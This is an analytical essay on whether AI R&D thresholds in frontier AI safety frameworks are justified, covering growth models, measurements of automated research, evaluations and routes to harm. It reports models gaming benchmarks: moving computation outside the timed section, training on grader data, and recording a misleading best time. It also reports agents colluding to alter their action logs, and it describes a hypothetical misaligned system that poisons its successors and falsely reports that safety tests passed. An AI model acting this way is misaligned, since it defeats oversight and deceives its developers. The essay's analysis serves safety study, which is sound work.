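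*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a much more general model, in which discoveries in one field raise productivity in others and higher economic output pays for more research. Bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in the model if tasks are automated fast enough. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years.

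This result is only limited evidence for a software intelligence explosion because it relies on feedback from hardware and the wider economy, which a software intelligence explosion would lack. The simulation also starts with fully automated software research, so it can't show how soon AI will take over the last human tasks. Chan and colleagues call the evidence indirect and note that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

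### Lambert's case for stubborn human tasks

In a 2025 Interconnects essay criticising the AI 2027 forecast, Nathan Lambert gave reasons to expect that humans will keep doing some tasks for a long time. Lambert argued that AI research is much messier than improving a score. Researchers look through data, build intuitions and sometimes gamble on a large training run on the strength of a hunch. While developing the model Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues found that a small set of synthetic examples of following instructions also improved mathematics and reasoning. Lambert considered this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score. On this view, AI systems might become excellent at trial and error without having the kind of idea that led people to attempt GPT-3.

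Lambert also doubted that rapid gains on benchmarks showed rapid progress in general. Companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay for data that looks almost identical to the questions. They are also short of computing power, so Lambert thought they were unlikely to give AI researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth of it.

A reader who thinks an explosion is likely replied that AI 2027 already allows for much of this. It assumes that AI able to do all the coding would make research only about five times as fast (the reader's own estimate was about three times). It then assumes that getting from there to AI that can do the whole job, including the messy work with data, would take roughly five years of research at human speed, and its larger speed-ups come only after that.

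So the disagreement is mostly about how long the remaining tasks will stay unautomated, and some of Lambert's evidence is now old. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can sometimes predict which research ideas will work more accurately than human experts can. AI is therefore capable of some research judgement, although choosing between ideas is easier than having them. If Lambert is right about the remaining tasks, they could block an explosion for years. But even the reader's threefold speed-up from coding alone would be enough to triple software progress, as in Anthropic's example, if progress sped up as much as research did.

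### Waiting for models to train

Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If every new generation needed a full run of that length, a company could produce at most four generations a year, however quickly its AI researchers had ideas. This would rule out an explosion within weeks, but progress over a year could still be fast. If each of the four generations used software 2.3 times as efficient as the last, the total gain would be about 27-fold, the amount in Anthropic's example.

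Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought presents as a rough research note, concludes that retraining would not stop software progress from accelerating. Forethought's Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made training runs more efficient in the past, so a company could use later improvements to shorten its runs.

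Suppose software becomes four times as efficient with each generation. A company could keep its 90-day training run and get the benefit of four times as much computing power, or cut the run to 45 days and still get the benefit of twice as much. If it kept halving the run, the next two would take about 23 and 11 days, but each generation would improve less than it would with a 90-day run.

In Forethought's simulations, if the first training run lasts 100 days, an intelligence explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and it takes more than ten months in total unless the assumptions are very extreme. If the first run lasts 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long as it would without retraining, and usually more than seven months in total. The simulated explosion ends only when capabilities approach infinity, so very large gains would come earlier.

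A company could avoid some of the wait by improving the same model repeatedly. It can give a finished model further training, better tools or more efficient code for running it, then put the improved version back to work on research. Chan and colleagues consider this a possible workaround but say it is unclear how far it can go. A completely new design, as the transformer once was, would probably still need to be trained from scratch. Lambert doubts an explosion but is confident that companies will learn to keep training models while people are using them, though this would leave no time for the usual safety training.

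Training time would probably delay an explosion by months. The effect could be larger if the most valuable improvements always required long training runs, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much time-consuming steps would slow progress.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

AI research could accelerate without AI getting better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which help it do economically valuable work generally. The software loop needs only the narrow capabilities. Each new model might make the next one cheaper to train, with less and less time between improvements, without any of them getting much better at running a hospital or managing a building site.

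A narrow acceleration could happen because computers can check many improvements to algorithms automatically, while useful data about other work is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. They suggest it could solve long-standing problems in mathematics and lead to new materials through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields remained slow.

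A narrow acceleration could still become a broad one, depending largely on whether AI can invent a much better way to learn. Forethought argues that a trained model often fails outside the tasks it has learned, but that a good learning method works in many fields. The same method mastered both chess and Go, and the transformer, originally designed for processing text, also works for sound and images. If AI systems doing research inside a data centre invented a method that learned from as few examples as a person needs, companies could use it to train AI for almost any job. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this might happen, but think these systems could remain poor at this kind of breakthrough while continuing to improve their benchmark scores.

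Even a narrow acceleration could be one of the brief growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, half for steps that AI can improve and half for steps that it can't. Making the first half twice as efficient cuts the total to $75 million, and making it ten times as efficient cuts it to $55 million. The total can't fall below $50 million unless AI also starts to improve the other steps, so until then overall efficiency can at most double.

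The size of a spurt depends on how much of the work AI can improve. If the improvable steps made up 97% of the cost, efficiency could rise about 33-fold before the remaining 3% prevented further gains. A rise that large within a year would exceed the 27-fold gain in Anthropic's example, so a company that expected the spurt to continue could cross the threshold.

### Slow effects outside AI companies

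Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, argue that adoption and real-world testing would limit its effects even if its capabilities suddenly jumped. In Narayanan's example, a drug takes three years to design and twelve years to test in clinical trials. An AI system that designed it instantly would cut the total from fifteen years to twelve, making the whole process only 1.25 times as fast.

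Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, also concede that even AI systems far better than people in general might not speed up technological progress much, because scientists would still need time for experiments, suppliers would have to produce specialised materials, and companies would have to comply with regulations. Experience so far also fits this account. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. However, the survey can't show how firms would respond to much more capable systems.

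These delays would do little to stop a software intelligence explosion, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research almost immediately. They would weaken the slower feedback loops that run through revenue and hardware. Companies have less money for chips if customers adopt AI slowly, and local opposition can keep them from building data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They add that governments could stop an acceleration that was technically possible.

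Slow adoption also offers less protection where AI can act entirely through computers, as in hacking. In other areas, most firms could see little difference in their own work even if AI research doubled in pace and a company crossed Anthropic's threshold.

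## What has been measured so far

AI R&D thresholds have some empirical basis, even though nobody has observed the effects of fully automated AI research. Companies and outside evaluators have collected a lot of data on partly automated research, most of it in 2026. But the data cover four different quantities, and people often cite one as if it were another.

The share of code or research work that AI does is the easiest thing to measure. AI's effect on researchers' productivity is harder to measure, because it requires comparing what they get done with AI to what they would have done without it. Evaluators can also give models research tasks and score the results. The pace of AI progress, which Anthropic's dramatic-acceleration clause and OpenAI's lagging indicator both depend on, is the hardest to measure.

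### Why AI can write most of the code without speeding up progress much

Suppose a company's researchers used to spend 20% of their time writing code, and AI now writes 95% of that code instantly. The researchers still do 81% of their original work, so they complete the same research about 1.23 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.81). If their computing power for experiments stays the same, and experiments matter as much as labour (the borderline case, with ρ at 0), research effort is multiplied by the square root of 1.23, a rise of about 11%. If half of AI progress comes from growth in computing power, as in Anthropic's example of its threshold, overall progress speeds up by only about 6%.

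Research could also speed up greatly while AI's share of the code stayed at 95%. If AI later did the other 80% of the researchers' work ten times as fast as they did, they would be about 11 times as productive as they were originally. Once AI's share of the code is above 90%, it can barely rise any further, so it is of little use for measuring the pace of research.

### How much of the work AI does

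Claude wrote a few percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase before the company released its coding agent in February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026, as Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*. In September 2026 it wrote more than 90% of code contributions, according to a stock-market filing summarised by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Part of the rise may come from how the company counts, since its leaders were already estimating 90% or more in the spring by including scripts and experimental code that never reach the main codebase.

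The volume of code has grown even faster. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By the third quarter, according to the filing, the figure was more than 45 times. If research sped up in proportion to code volume, Anthropic's research would have become more than five times as fast from one quarter to the next, and none of the other evidence supports that. The company warned that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

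Some of the new code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic had not thought the errors worth four years of an engineer's time, so counting the fixes as four years of labour saved would exaggerate what the company gained.

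Anthropic has started to publish a measure of research work, which is more informative than a measure of code. Using a scale from Epoch AI, Anthropic's own models rated Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, gives the March figure as 1%. It also reports that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

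These ratings could easily give AI too much credit, as human observers have. In their first weeks using Claude Mythos Preview, several Anthropic staff thought the model had made a major research contribution on its own. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company followed up and found that each contribution was real but smaller or different from what people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. A model that rates logs of finished work could miss such instructions too. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in outside evaluators to check figures like this one.

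OpenAI published similar data in September. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Before June, agents worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest users more than $7,000.

Agent time measures effort rather than results, since four hours spent on a hopeless approach still count toward the total. OpenAI's breakdown of what the agents wrote is more useful. In January it was mostly code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were doing more of every kind of research work, especially technical help and monitoring experiments. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Several teams that held sessions to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance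 fall, and one stopped holding them.

### How much faster researchers work

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded extra work such as the 800 fixes. Anthropic found the answer plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

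People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers do 246 real tasks, and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they thought it had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. Those tools are now far out of date, and a follow-up trial with newer ones suggested a speed-up. But METR had trouble running it, because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and the tasks they held back were probably the ones where AI helped most.

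The 2025 trial is still good evidence that a survey can get even the direction of AI's effect on researchers' speed wrong, but it is not evidence that AI slows researchers down today. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like Anthropic's. METR later suspected that the reports for Mythos Preview were too high.

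Anthropic estimated that even a true fourfold productivity gain would speed up overall progress less than twofold. Doubling the pace would require a gain of roughly 40-fold.

Anthropic did not publish the calculation, but readers can infer it from the company's example of a doubled pace, in which software progress has to become three times as fast. If a 40-fold gain in productivity has that effect, each doubling of productivity makes software progress about 23% faster. A fourfold gain is two doublings, so it would make software progress about 1.5 times as fast and overall progress about 1.25 times as fast. Someone who thinks researchers can easily make up for a shortage of compute would get a higher figure from the same survey.

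OpenAI has a more direct measure, which is whether agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But someone had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI.

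### What models can do on research tasks

Until recently, companies could rule out automated research by showing that a model failed at fairly simple research tasks. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026, Mythos Preview had made it 52 times as fast. The size of the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so this result doesn't mean that real training runs would speed up 52 times. But the comparison between models is fair because the test is the same each time.

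Mythos Preview beat the best human results on nearly all of Anthropic's automated research tests, and the company did not run them for Mythos 5.1 in September. Passing them does not prove that a model can do a researcher's job, because each test has a fixed goal and a quick, clear score. A model can also cheat to raise such a score. In one attempt at the training task, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. In another test, it found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these attempts from its results.

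Models have also done well on some problems that don't specify a method. Two Anthropic researchers spent about a week studying how to use a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best results they could expect. A group of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. In an outside test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key ideas behind an unpublished machine-learning result, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed between several days and a week to get as far, but noted that the answers were unusually easy to check.

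The evidence that models can judge for themselves what research is worth trying is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asked models to suggest the next step instead. An AI judge that knew how each investigation ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, the best model of the previous November. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher had chosen badly, so the results don't show that a model could lead a project. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

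METR also found that judgement was the weak point when it tested Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. The model was markedly better than Anthropic's earlier public models at speeding up the training of a small language model on a limited budget, but it fell short of experts on an open-ended research report and on judging conceptual arguments. In a statement printed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. Researchers often get less feedback on real projects than in a test, and that feedback takes more resources to obtain.

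Anthropic staff give an example of poor research judgement by Mythos Preview. After a user asked it to make a piece of code faster, the model ran about 160 further experiments, most of which timed the same code again. It recorded an unusually quick run of 7.47 microseconds as a new best, though it had noted that the typical time was about 7.58. A human researcher who did this would be misleading themselves or their colleagues. If thousands of agents worked this way, a company could run far more experiments without learning much more.

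Anthropic has since built a harder test, CoBench, from its own history. It places a model at a past moment in the company's records, with the code, logs and internal messages of that day, and the model must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mythos 5.1 scored below that and slightly below Claude Opus 5, even though staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The 85% bar is a judgement, and a model could pass it without being able to choose a research direction. Still, a test based on real problems is much closer to what the threshold describes than a test of how much a model can speed up a small program.

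### Whether AI progress has sped up

Progress has sped up on at least one measure. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. That length used to double about every seven months and has more recently doubled about every four. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 two years later. For Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, because the model was near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

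Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In April, it drew one line through the scores of its earlier models and another through those leading up to Mythos Preview. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the first one ended. Taken alone, this would suggest that the pace of Anthropic's progress had at least roughly doubled.

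Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the change. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said the AI models of the time had not helped much. Anthropic acknowledges that this is its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the advances are secret. The timing fits its explanation, since any help would have come from earlier, weaker models. For the same reason, the scores could not show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute to later models.

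By September, Anthropic had scores for those later models. Mythos 5 scored 159.5, Opus 5 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 162.0. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the order of the three is uncertain. Anthropic judged that the jump with Mythos Preview was a one-time event and that progress had since returned to its earlier rate, from a higher starting point. A single important discovery could produce a jump like that. If AI were already driving a strong feedback loop, progress should have kept accelerating.

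AI could be contributing a lot to research even if the line stays steady. Anthropic says its recent models have been a key factor in *maintaining* the current rate of progress. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be doing a growing share of the work needed to maintain that rate. The latest version of Anthropic's framework does not count this as crossing the threshold, but a company in that position would depend heavily on AI for its research, and the chart would show little sign of it.

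The data also lag behind current progress. Anthropic acknowledges that it would have trouble measuring a very recent acceleration, and few benchmarks are hard enough for its newest models. Both problems would get worse if progress sped up.

### The companies' own verdicts

In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed its AI R&D threshold was getting harder and more subjective. The table lists its later verdicts. The June verdict comes from Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the August verdict from a risk report that Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarised, and the last from the securities filing that Zinner reported.

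| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic assessed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Not crossed, but with less confidence than for any earlier model |
| June | Mythos 5 | Not crossed; well below human engineers and on the expected trend |
| August | Its most capable models in mid-July | Research significantly faster because of AI, but not twice as fast |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Not crossed; no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI, and no model close to replacing its researchers |
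| November | Its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build | Crossed |

In both April and September, Anthropic's most important evidence came from staff who had used the models extensively in their daily work. They did not think the models were close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. For Mythos Preview, the official responsible for the safety framework made this judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. A survey of 18 staff supported it. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

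This is good evidence against full substitution, but weaker evidence against dramatic acceleration. METR made this criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, saying it overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Anthropic had already argued, in its April card for Mythos Preview, that narrow abilities could drive such a speed-up only if they were extreme, and that its staff would notice if they were. That may be true of a single exceptional skill, but it is less convincing if AI gradually takes over most of the ordinary work, since software progress could triple while people still did about a quarter of what they used to do.

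METR had seen extensive confidential data when it judged in November that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. This judgement casts some doubt on the August verdict, but outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it removed the evidence because it could help other AI developers go faster. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

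The change from "not crossed" in September to "crossed" in November therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic measured a sudden acceleration. The September verdict concerned one model and what the company had observed, while the November verdict also relied on models that Anthropic expected to build, which its framework allows. A company about to sell shares has some reason to emphasise how quickly it is advancing, but also some reason not to declare that it has crossed a danger threshold. Neither motive shows that the verdict is wrong, but both are reasons to want outside evaluators to publish more of what they see.

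OpenAI said in its September report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than its figures for agents and experiments. It described the effect on research as "meaningfully accelerating" but didn't give a multiple.

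The evidence only partly answers the critic's charge that the thresholds have no empirical basis. AI does much of the work in AI research, and the companies' most careful public estimates suggest that it speeds up progress by less than a factor of two. None of the data show whether the acceleration would sustain itself after full automation, so the critic is right that this part of the case still depends on models and judgement.

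### What experts expect

Expert opinion can partly fill that gap, though not reliably. Field and colleagues' 2025 interviews help explain why AI researchers disagree about explosive growth, but they do not give probabilities.

In a small pilot study the same year, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Anthropic's threshold is a twofold acceleration, so the same people would presumably have given it a higher probability. They made their forecasts before any of the 2026 results, which might have raised or lowered their estimates.

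People inside the companies tend to expect more. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Clark sees evidence that outsiders don't, but he also works for a company trying to build such a model. His forecast doesn't contradict the experts' 20%, because it concerns who does the research, while METR asked how fast the research would go. An AI model could train its successor in 2028 at about the same pace as the people it replaced.

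## Whether the threshold is justified without an explosion

Researchers have described several ways automated AI research could cause a catastrophe without a software intelligence explosion, contrary to premise 2 of the objection.

Some need a moderate speed-up, in which AI progress becomes two or three times as fast and then stays at that pace. Others could lead to harm even if AI did research at the same pace as the people it replaced.

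### Losing sight of how models are built

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research (2026) describe how AI companies are handing their research to AI agents in stages. The agents first do the work, then review it, and finally make decisions such as which experiments to run and whether a new model is safe to use. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the resulting risk of losing control over AI does not depend on an intelligence explosion and grows as people give up more of the work, whatever the pace.

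People still make the main decisions, but they now review very little of AI agents' work. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two records in a thousand, people read at most about one record in a million.

This may be less alarming than it sounds, because most of the work is routine and a good monitor could direct people to the few records that matter. The important figure is how many serious problems both the monitors and the people miss. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers. They suggest planting flaws in the agents' work, such as a hidden backdoor in code, and counting how many nobody catches. American airports test their security staff similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto the X-ray display.

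Losing sight of the work removes a protection, but it leads to catastrophe only if there is also a problem for people to miss, such as a mistake in a safety test or an employee misusing a model. People can lose sight of the work even if research doesn't speed up, and companies have a strong reason to let that happen. Anthropic reports that Claude's work sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so a session that never had to wait would finish in about a fifth of the time.

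### A misaligned system that shapes its successors

The most serious problem that people could miss is a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Suppose a company uses such a system to prepare training data for the next model and to test whether that model is safe. The system could choose data that gave the next model the same goals, then report that the tests had found no problems. The company would then use the new model to help develop its successor, which might inherit the goals too. Pistillo and colleagues call this a misalignment cycle. Each system is more capable than the last, so it can do more harm.

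None of these steps requires research to speed up. In Forethought's rough research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote much of the work on the explosion model, likewise writes that the threat of poisoned successors begins well before AI significantly accelerates progress.

The pace of AI development affects how far the damage spreads, even if that pace never increases. If investigators need six months to find a planted flaw, a company that builds a new generation every six months will have passed it to one successor by then, while a company that builds one every month will have passed it to six.

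The full cycle is hypothetical, but there is evidence for parts of it. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Chan and colleagues point to the Hugging Face break-in, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to alter the records of their actions. Those agents got around their developer's controls without an intelligence explosion, though they did not corrupt a successor.

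### Less time to prepare

Faster AI research would bring dangerous abilities sooner, but some defences against them would not arrive any faster. Chan and colleagues contrast hacking with biology. In hacking, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI. In biology, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it out person by person. AI could speed up the design of both without doing much to speed up this last step.

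Suppose a government needs three years to build enough vaccine factories, and at the normal pace of research AI will be able to help design a new pathogen in four years. The factories will be ready a year early. If the pace of AI research doubles, AI gains this ability in two years, and the country is unprotected for a year. The pace doubles only once and then stays constant, so this risk can arise from a moderate speed-up without an explosion.

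The result depends on how much time there was to spare. If the factories had taken only one year to build, doubling the pace of research would have done no harm. AI could also speed up safety research, as Chan and colleagues concede. In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord nevertheless expects AI that improves AI to speed up capabilities more than safety research, companies' deliberations and society's ability to respond. His view is most convincing where protection depends on things AI cannot speed up, such as building factories or passing legislation.

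### Stolen models and concentrated power

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes how a state that had fallen far behind in AI could steal a model able to do AI research and quickly become competitive. It could pull ahead if it spent more on automated research than others or took less care over safety. If one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate, a thief with a hundredth of those chips could still run tens of thousands, though a shortage of compute for experiments would limit what these automated researchers achieved.

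This route requires faster research by the thief, but not by the company that built the model. The thief must then use the speed-up for something dangerous, such as developing weapons or carelessly building more powerful AI. Davidson adds that a theft by a reckless state could make it extremely difficult for countries to agree on a pause.

Concentration of power depends more on speed. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If both start to progress three times as fast, the rival is still six months behind, but those six months now contain as much progress as 18 months used to. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military technology into a decisive one, and that rivals might attack first to prevent it. They also accept that technology may spread quickly enough to preserve the balance. A moderate speed-up is enough to widen the gap in capability,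 but an explosion would make it much easier to see how one company or state could overpower everyone else.

Power could also become concentrated without anyone's lead growing. People who want to seize power normally need many others to cooperate, and Chan and colleagues note that automating important state functions would reduce that need. This could happen at any speed of AI progress, as long as the AI could do the jobs reliably.

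### Automated research in other fields

Automated research in energy, robotics or weapons, which Anthropic's threshold also covers, could be dangerous even if AI improved no further. But Anthropic tests only AI research for now, so this danger justifies the threshold only if automation of AI research is a good early indicator of automation in the other fields.

Karnofsky gives several reasons to think the threshold is justified without an explosion. Developers are especially likely to train their models for AI research, its experiments give fairly quick results, and the work needs little physical presence. Tests of AI research ability may also be easier to design. Karnofsky concludes that it may make sense to give priority to testing AI research even if the feedback loop is not a risk, which contradicts premise 2. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he is not a neutral source, and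 he later led the development of the company's current framework. Still, at least one of the people who design these thresholds had a reason for them besides an explosion.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says the early-indicator claim is likely correct, but asks Anthropic to argue for it explicitly, ideally by comparing signs of automation in several sciences. The warning could come too late if AI learned to design some kinds of weapon before it could replace AI researchers, or very early if AI mastered AI research years before it could do much in a physical laboratory.

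The table sets out what each route needs.

| Route to harm | Speed it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| People lose sight of how models are built | None | A flaw or misuse that they then miss |
| A misaligned system shapes its successors | None | A misaligned system with a role in training or testing |
| Less time to prepare for biological and cyber risks | A moderate speed-up | Defences that AI cannot hurry |
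| A thief uses a stolen model as a research workforce | A speed-up for the thief only | Enough chips, and a dangerous project |
| Power gathers in one company or state | A moderate speed-up, or perhaps an explosion for complete dominance | Rivals that cannot catch up |
| AI automates weapons, energy or robotics research | None | Abilities that carry over from AI research |

Premise 2 is therefore too strong. All six routes include uncertain steps, but so does an intelligence explosion, and companies require only a plausible route when they set a threshold.

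### The early-warning defence

Defenders of the threshold also argue that it would give warning of the capability. They expect the capability to appear first inside AI companies, where outsiders might not notice it, and they say warning is needed because safeguards take a long time to build.

Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that could meaningfully speed up AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them. Those who expected internal use most often mentioned the advantage over competitors and the shortage of computing power, since chips that serve customers cannot also do research. As a reason for release, researchers pointed out that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors.

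Events have since given the first group some support. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company was less confident in its risk assessment of this model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements.

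Outsiders learned about that model because Anthropic voluntarily adopted a policy of reporting on internal models. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies disclose such information voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own measures, and that the reports they publish with new models do not show how much research they have handed to AI. Even invited evaluators get incomplete information. During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, a planned check of how much computing power went to safety work was dropped midway.

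A threshold can make companies reveal more. Anthropic's policy requires outside review if a model has crossed the AI R&D threshold and the company withholds so much of its Risk Report that readers can no longer judge the conclusions. At least one reviewer must then read a nearly complete version and publish an opinion. This is useful whether or not progress accelerates, because the public could otherwise miss a dangerous level of automation.

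The third part of the defence is that some safeguards take a long time to build. Karnofsky thinks that commitments of this kind suit safeguards that a company cannot put in place quickly, such as security that can stop a hostile state from stealing a model. Chan and colleagues add that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years. If security takes 18 months to build, a company that starts when the danger is obvious will be 18 months late. How early the threshold should take effect depends on the speed of progress, but companies need some lead time at any speed.

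The defence is a good argument for testing, reporting and preparation, which lose much of their value if they come late. It is a much weaker argument for halting development, because a company can decide to halt later, when it knows more. The defence also depends on the routes to harm, since a warning is worth little if no harm would follow.

### Acting on an uncertain model

Acting on a useful warning can still do more harm than good. Karnofsky proposes a test: safeguards should reduce expected damage by enough to outweigh their expense and the harm from delaying useful technology. Expected damage is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so one can apply this test without knowing whether the explosion model is true.

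The figures in this example are invented. A company is about to fully automate its research. A catastrophe would cost the world $1 trillion. Without new safeguards, the chance of one is 10% if there is an intelligence explosion and 1% if there isn't. A light response of tighter security, complete logs and outside review would lower these chances to 8% and 0.7%. Halting development until the company has much stronger protections would instead lower them to 4% and 0.5%.

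| Response | Cost | Expected damage avoided if there is an explosion | Expected damage avoided if there is no explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $2 billion | $20 billion | $3 billion |
| Halt | $30 billion | $60 billion | $5 billion |

If critics are right that an explosion is the only route to catastrophe, the last column should contain only zeros. The light response costs $2 billion and would avoid $20 billion of damage in an explosion, so it is then worth its cost only if the probability of an explosion is above 10%. A halt costs $28 billion more than the light response and would avoid $40 billion more damage, so it is the better choice only if that probability is above 70%.

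Counting the other routes changes the first answer completely. The light response now avoids at least $3 billion of expected damage for $2 billion, so it is worthwhile even if an explosion is impossible. The case for a halt hardly changes. If p is the probability of an explosion, a halt is better than the light response only when:

40p + 2(1 − p) > 28

This is true when p is above about 68%. The modest response therefore doesn't need the explosion model, though the drastic one does.

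If the light response instead avoided only $1 billion of damage without an explosion, it would no longer pay for itself in that case, and would be worthwhile only if the probability of an explosion were above about 5%. Without an explosion, the threshold's justification depends on whether fairly cheap safeguards reduce the other risks enough to cover their cost. No published estimate settles whether they do. Karnofsky puts the possible damage from biological weapons at trillions of dollars but gives no figure for automated AI research, whose largest risks he calls speculative and highly debatable.

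Timing also favours the light response, because strong security and good records take time to build, and a company that has them can still halt later if the evidence gets worse. The commitment is conditional, so a company whose models never become good enough at research will pay for little more than the tests.

### Overlap with other thresholds

A critic can accept the other routes and still object that they don't justify the AI R&D threshold. Anthropic has separate thresholds for misaligned systems and for biological and chemical weapons. Its February 2026 risk report lists sabotage and automated research as different threat models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, describes Anthropic's August report as also separating the two and setting out the automated research model less formally. If the other thresholds already cover sabotage and weapons, speed might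 be the only distinct reason for the AI R&D threshold.

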